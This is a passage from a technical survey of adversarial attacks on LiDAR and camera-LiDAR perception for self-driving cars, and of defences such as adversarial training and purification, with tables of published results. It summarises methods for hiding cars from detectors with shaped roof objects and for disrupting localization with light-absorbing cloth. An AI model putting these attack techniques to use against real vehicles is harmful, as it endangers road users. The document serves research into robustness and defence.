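where b* is the car's true box, b is a predicted box and s is the detector's confidence in it. A box with an IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 contributes 1.84. If the confidence falls to 0.1, it contributes only 0.08. A second term keeps the surface smooth.

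The main target was PIXOR, a detector that divides space into small cells and records only whether each cell contains a point. This step has no useful gradient, so the attack used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of 16 shapes and creates new ones by mixing and randomly altering the old. A gradient attack worked about as well on a version of PIXOR that has gradients.

In simulations on KITTI, a driving dataset recorded in Germany, the object hid 77.3% of the cars that PIXOR had detected. The unaltered starting shape had little effect. A car counts as hidden if no predicted box has an IoU above 0.7 with the true one, so some "hidden" cars may still have had a badly placed box. Objects designed for PointPillars hid 57.5% of cars from it, and those designed for PointRCNN hid 32.3%. PointRCNN can propose a box from every point, so a nearby car with many points is very hard to hide from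 it.

Tu and colleagues tried two defences. In the first, they put a random object on one car in each training scene. In the second, adversarial training, they updated the object by one step for every training step of the detector and restarted from a random shape every 30 steps. They then designed a new object to attack each retrained detector. They also altered 3D models of ordinary objects that people carry on cars, moving each corner point by at most 3 centimetres. The table gives the share of cars hidden from PIXOR and PIXOR's average precision on ordinary scans.

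| Training | Free shape | Couch | Canoe | Table | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3% | 68.6% | 59.5% | 48.0% | 74.4 |
| Random objects | 14.4% | 12.4% | 19.6% | 11.5% | 74.9 |
| Adversarial training | 10.8% | 5.6% | 18.7% | 4.9% | 74.0 |

Training on random objects accounts for most of the improvement, although random noise had hardly helped image classifiers. This is probably because the original training scans contained very few cars with anything on the roof, so even random examples gave the detector something new to learn. Compared with training on random objects, adversarial training lowered the free shape's success rate by another 3.6 percentage points and reduced average precision by about one point.

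These results are more convincing than a test with stored attacks because the attacker designed a new object for each defended detector. But a more thorough search might find more effective shapes, and the researchers did not build the objects and test them on a road.

### Adding a camera

Many vehicles combine LiDAR with cameras. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) gave the roof object a colour pattern as well as a shape, and simulated how it would look to both sensors. They attacked a detector called MMF on KITTI and on XENITH, their own dataset from North American cities.

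An attack succeeded if it hid the car or made the detector report a vehicle that wasn't there. Attacks with the object succeeded 49.8% of the time on XENITH. They succeeded almost as often (49.6%) when the researchers optimised the object only for its effect on the camera, but only 15.3% of the time when they optimised it only for LiDAR. A similar attack on a LiDAR-only detector succeeded 32.6% of the time. Adding the camera therefore made the detector more robust to attacks through LiDAR but let attackers succeed more often by targeting the camera.

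Creating a new object for every batch would have taken too long, so Tu and colleagues adapted Free adversarial training. They kept one object and updated it five times for each training step of the detector. This reduced the attack's success rate from 49.8% to 15.0%. Adding layers that smooth the camera features reduced it to 10.8%, and average precision fell only from 84.6 to 84.0. Compressing the images as JPEGs, a much simpler defence, had almost no effect.

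Adversarial training and smoothing helped mainly with hidden cars, whose share fell from 43.2% to 3.6%. The share of attacks that produced a false detection fell only from 11.8% to 7.5%. Many of the false detections were far from the object, which the researchers attribute to how the detector combines camera and LiDAR data. It projects each LiDAR point into the camera image and attaches the image features found there to the point. A roof 15 metres away and a stretch of road 60 metres away can appear next to each other in the image, so an error of a few pixels can attach the roof object's features to points on the distant road. Such errors happen because the camera captures the scene at one instant while the LiDAR is still rotating, and training on more attacks doesn't correct this mismatch.

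Training a detector against attacks on only one sensor can make it less robust to attacks on another. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, found that this often happened in detectors that combine camera and LiDAR data to draw boxes around cars in the image. The effect was smaller when the training attacks changed only the areas inside the cars' boxes. Training against attacks on both sensors avoided many of these problems but did not significantly improve robustness.

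Combining a camera with radar is not a defence on its own. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five such systems and found that even moderate changes to the camera image severely reduced performance, because the systems rely mainly on the camera.

### Which LiDAR detectors are most robust?

LiDAR detectors differ in how they process points. Voxel-based detectors divide space into small boxes called voxels and usually average the points in each. Pillar-based detectors use tall columns instead, and point-based detectors work on the points directly. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Zhang, Hou and Yuan, 2022) compares eight detectors on KITTI using mAP, the mean of the average precision for cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

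The table shows the percentage of its clean mAP that each detector kept under four attacks. Two attacks move points by up to 10 centimetres; one uses the detector's own gradients, and the other transfers perturbations from a network that labels points. Of the remaining two, one drops 2% of the points and the other adds 164 points.

| Detector | Input | Moved, white-box | Moved, transferred | Dropped | Added |
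|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | Voxels | 70.8% | 48.1% | 67.9% | 85.5% |
| Voxel-RCNN | Voxels | 80.2% | 60.0% | 64.8% | 91.5% |
| Part-A² | Voxels | 75.1% | 47.4% | 64.5% | 92.6% |
| PDV | Voxels | 61.6% | 61.7% | 48.1% | 64.1% |
| PV-RCNN | Voxels and points | 49.8% | 43.2% | 63.2% | 90.6% |
| PointPillars | Pillars | 7.3% | 80.2% | 65.1% | 89.8% |
| 3DSSD | Points | 19.1% | 62.2% | 57.8% | 68.3% |
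| PointRCNN | Points | 14.4% | 56.9% | 68.5% | 72.9% |

Most voxel-based detectors look much more robust than point-based ones in the first result column, but the transferred attack damages SECOND, Voxel-RCNN and Part-A² more than the white-box attack does, which is a warning sign that the white-box attack failed. Averaging gives every point in a voxel the same gradient, so the attack moves them all in the same direction. Some then cross into a neighbouring voxel, an effect that the gradient doesn't include.

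The gradients were so misleading that a 7-centimetre PGD attack slightly raised SECOND's mAP, to 103.2% of its clean value. Moving the points in the opposite direction lowered it to 85.7%. Zhang and colleagues used this reversed attack on voxel-based detectors in their later tests and caution against concluding that these detectors are more robust.

PointPillars' weakness was traced to its input features, which include each point's distance from the centre of its pillar and from the average position of the pillar's points. Without these distances, PointPillars kept 64.3% of its mAP instead of 7.3%.

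*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, July 2026) ranked the detectors differently. It tested two older and two newer detectors with five attacks designed for LiDAR. On the nuScenes driving dataset, moving points lowered the average precision for cars by 10.0% on PointPillars and 65.5% on the voxel-based CenterPoint. Adding points lowered it by 85.4% on PointPillars and 3.9% on CenterPoint. The two rankings are not directly comparable because the 2022 study used different attacks and datasets, but a developer clearly can't choose a robust design by testing only one attack.

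Newer designs were not reliably safer. FocalFormer3D, a voxel-based transformer detector from 2023, scored highest of the four detectors on clean data from both datasets, but lost 88.5% of its average precision for cars on Waymo's dataset when the attack moved points. Chandorkar and colleagues recommend adding adversarial examples to the training data, but their main experiments do not test whether this protects detectors.

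### Adversarial training of LiDAR detectors

Zhang and colleagues tested adversarial training after trying simpler defences, such as rotating each scan before detection. Rotation raised the share of mAP that PointPillars kept under attack from 7.3% to 59.5%, but only to 7.7% when the attack took the rotation into account.

Adversarial training used one-step attacks that moved points by up to 5 centimetres, and testing used PGD attacks that moved them by up to 10 centimetres. Each table cell gives mAP on clean scans, then on attacked scans.

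| Detector | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 69.6 → 49.3 | 65.6 → 85.0 |
| Voxel-RCNN | 74.4 → 59.7 | 73.2 → 69.7 |
| Part-A² | 74.9 → 56.2 | 72.7 → 83.3 |
| PDV | 75.9 → 46.8 | 71.7 → 87.6 |
| PV-RCNN | 71.0 → 35.4 | 73.3 → 60.5 |
| PointPillars | 67.2 → 4.9 | 64.7 → 47.2 |
| 3DSSD | 71.5 → 13.6 | 69.9 → 34.7 |
| PointRCNN | 72.6 → 10.5 | 70.9 → 38.4 |

After adversarial training, the detectors SECOND, Part-A² and PDV score 11 to 19 points higher on attacked scans than on clean ones. A working attack should make detection harder, so these figures are not evidence of robustness. Label leaking is one possible explanation. The attack uses the true boxes to decide how to move the points, and a detector may learn to infer the boxes from how the points moved.

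The results for 3DSSD and PointRCNN are more believable, because these detectors use the points directly and gradients are more useful for attacking them. Adversarial training raised their scores under attack by 21 and 28 points, respectively, and lowered their scores on clean scans by less than 2 points. After this training, both still lost about half their mAP under attack.

Training on added points harmed the same two detectors. PointRCNN's clean mAP fell from 72.6 to 36.9, and its mAP under attack fell from 56.8 to 30.4. 3DSSD lost about as much on both measures.

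Zhang and colleagues proposed balanced adversarial focal training to reduce such losses. It converts the clean and adversarial losses into two shares that add up to 1, with the smaller share going to the larger loss:

p_clean, p_adv = softmax(−L_clean, −L_adv)

It then gives each loss the weight

w = −(1 − p)² · ln p + 0.5

and rescales the two weights so that they add up to 1. If the clean loss is 0.5 and the adversarial loss is 1.5, the weights are about 0.30 and 0.70, so training concentrates on whichever kind of scan the detector currently handles worse.

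This approach raised PointRCNN's clean mAP by 1.3 and lowered its mAP under attack by 3.1, compared with standard adversarial training against moved points. Against added points, it prevented much of the damage, but PointRCNN and 3DSSD still did worse on both clean and attacked scans than after ordinary training.

### Retraining a localization network once

A vehicle can estimate its movement by aligning two LiDAR scans, which is called registration. Given matched points pᵢ in one scan and qᵢ in the other, the network looks for the rotation R and shift t that minimise

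Σ wᵢ · ‖R pᵢ + t − qᵢ‖²

where wᵢ is its confidence in each match. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DisorientLiDAR*, attacked this process by hiding the places that contribute most to the alignment. They remove the points around those places in simulation, or cover the places with black cloth that absorbs the laser light.

Three registration networks were tested on KITTI, where an alignment counted as correct if it was within 0.5 degrees and 0.3 metres of the truth. With up to ten hidden regions, the share of correct alignments fell from 66.3% to 52.6% for HRegNet, from 72.9% to 56.9% for D3Feat, and from 94.4% to 78.9% for GeoTransformer.

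To defend the networks, Lao and colleagues fine-tuned them on between 200 and 1,000 attacked training samples. They tested them on other routes against the same kind of attack, with five hidden regions and cloths 2.1 metres wide. With 1,000 samples, HRegNet and D3Feat returned almost to their accuracy before the attack. GeoTransformer's errors returned close to their earlier level with only 200 samples.

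This is adversarial retraining, so it has the weakness described earlier that stored examples become stale. The hidden regions were the ones that mattered most to the original networks. After fine-tuning, a network may rely on different regions, which an attacker could find and cover. Lao and colleagues don't report choosing new regions for the retrained networks, so the test shows that the networks learned to cope without the regions they had originally relied on, but not whether they became harder to attack. The test also doesn't cover other numbers of hidden regions or sizes of cloth after retraining.

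Some of HRegNet's recovery may come from the extra training itself rather than from exposure to attacks. After fine-tuning on 1,000 samples, its position error under attack was lower than its original error without an attack. Fine-tuning another copy on the same number of unaltered scans would show how much of the improvement came from the attacked samples.

Some localization systems can't be adversarially trained. Autoware, an open driving platform, aligns scans with a map using a statistical method that has no neural network to retrain. In simulation, removing six regions from its scans at a crossroads still shifted its estimated position by up to 0.5 metres.

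### Purification for LiDAR segmentation

Many networks that label LiDAR points first convert the scan into a range image, with one row per laser beam and one column per horizontal direction. Each pixel holds the distance to the point. *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (Gkillas, Kapsali et al., 2025) showed that PGD attacks are more effective on this image than on the 3D points, because converting moved points into pixels removes part of the perturbation. Attacking the points lowered a network's IoU from 0.527 to 0.444, while attacking the image lowered it to 0.365.

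Their defence, DU-AP, leaves the segmentation network alone and cleans the image first. It looks for a purified image Y that minimises

½ ‖Y_attacked − Y‖² + λ·R(Y) + μ·‖∇ₕY‖²

The first term keeps Y close to the received image. R is a penalty learned from data, and the last term discourages sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. DU-AP runs five rounds of a learned approximation instead of solving this problem from scratch for every scan. It has about 50,000 parameters, compared with 4 million in the segmentation network.

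On SemanticPOSS, a dataset recorded on a university campus, DU-AP and the alternatives had these IoU scores at three attack budgets:

| Defence | ε = 3 | ε = 6 | ε = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.398 | 0.365 | 0.344 |
| Adversarial retraining | 0.449 | 0.431 | 0.432 |
| ATOP, a much larger purifier | 0.458 | 0.445 | 0.438 |
| DU-AP | 0.471 | 0.460 | 0.451 |

DU-AP recovers 57% to 59% of the lost IoU, compared with 40% to 48% for adversarial retraining. Gkillas and colleagues state a slightly higher figure for DU-AP, "over 60%". However, their attack formula covers only the segmentation network, not the purifier. DU-AP consists of ordinary differentiable layers, so an attacker could run PGD through both networks together, as with the point-cloud purifier APC. Without such a test, it is unclear whether DU-AP would keep its lead over adversarial retraining against an attacker who knows about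 the purifier.

### LiDAR-SHIELD

In October 2026, Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues released a framework, described in *LiDAR-SHIELD*, that can run adversarial attacks on different LiDAR models in their own software. For detectors, it measures mAP under attack, the share of clean mAP that remains, and the Chamfer distance between the original and attacked point clouds. For segmentation networks, it measures mIoU. It includes white-box and black-box attacks, but its first results don't cover any adversarially trained models.

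Those results also show why a developer shouldn't rely on the framework's standard PGD settings. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, PGD lowered the mIoU of the segmentation network LENet from 64.7 to 38.3, while the black-box Square Attack lowered it to 19.5. PGD is a white-box attack, so it should do at least as much damage. The step size is one likely cause. PGD took 40 steps of one-fortieth of the budget each, so a pixel could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction.

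### Tests on real vehicles

None of these studies tests an adversarially trained model on a real vehicle. Lao and colleagues drove a test platform with a 16-beam LiDAR past roadside objects covered in cloth, but they used the original networks, not the fine-tuned ones. Hiding a single region raised GeoTransformer's position error on one pair of scans from 0.13 to 5.95 metres. DU-AP has run on a demonstration vehicle with a 16-beam LiDAR and an onboard computer, but it is a purifier placed in front of a segmentation network, not an adversarially trained model.
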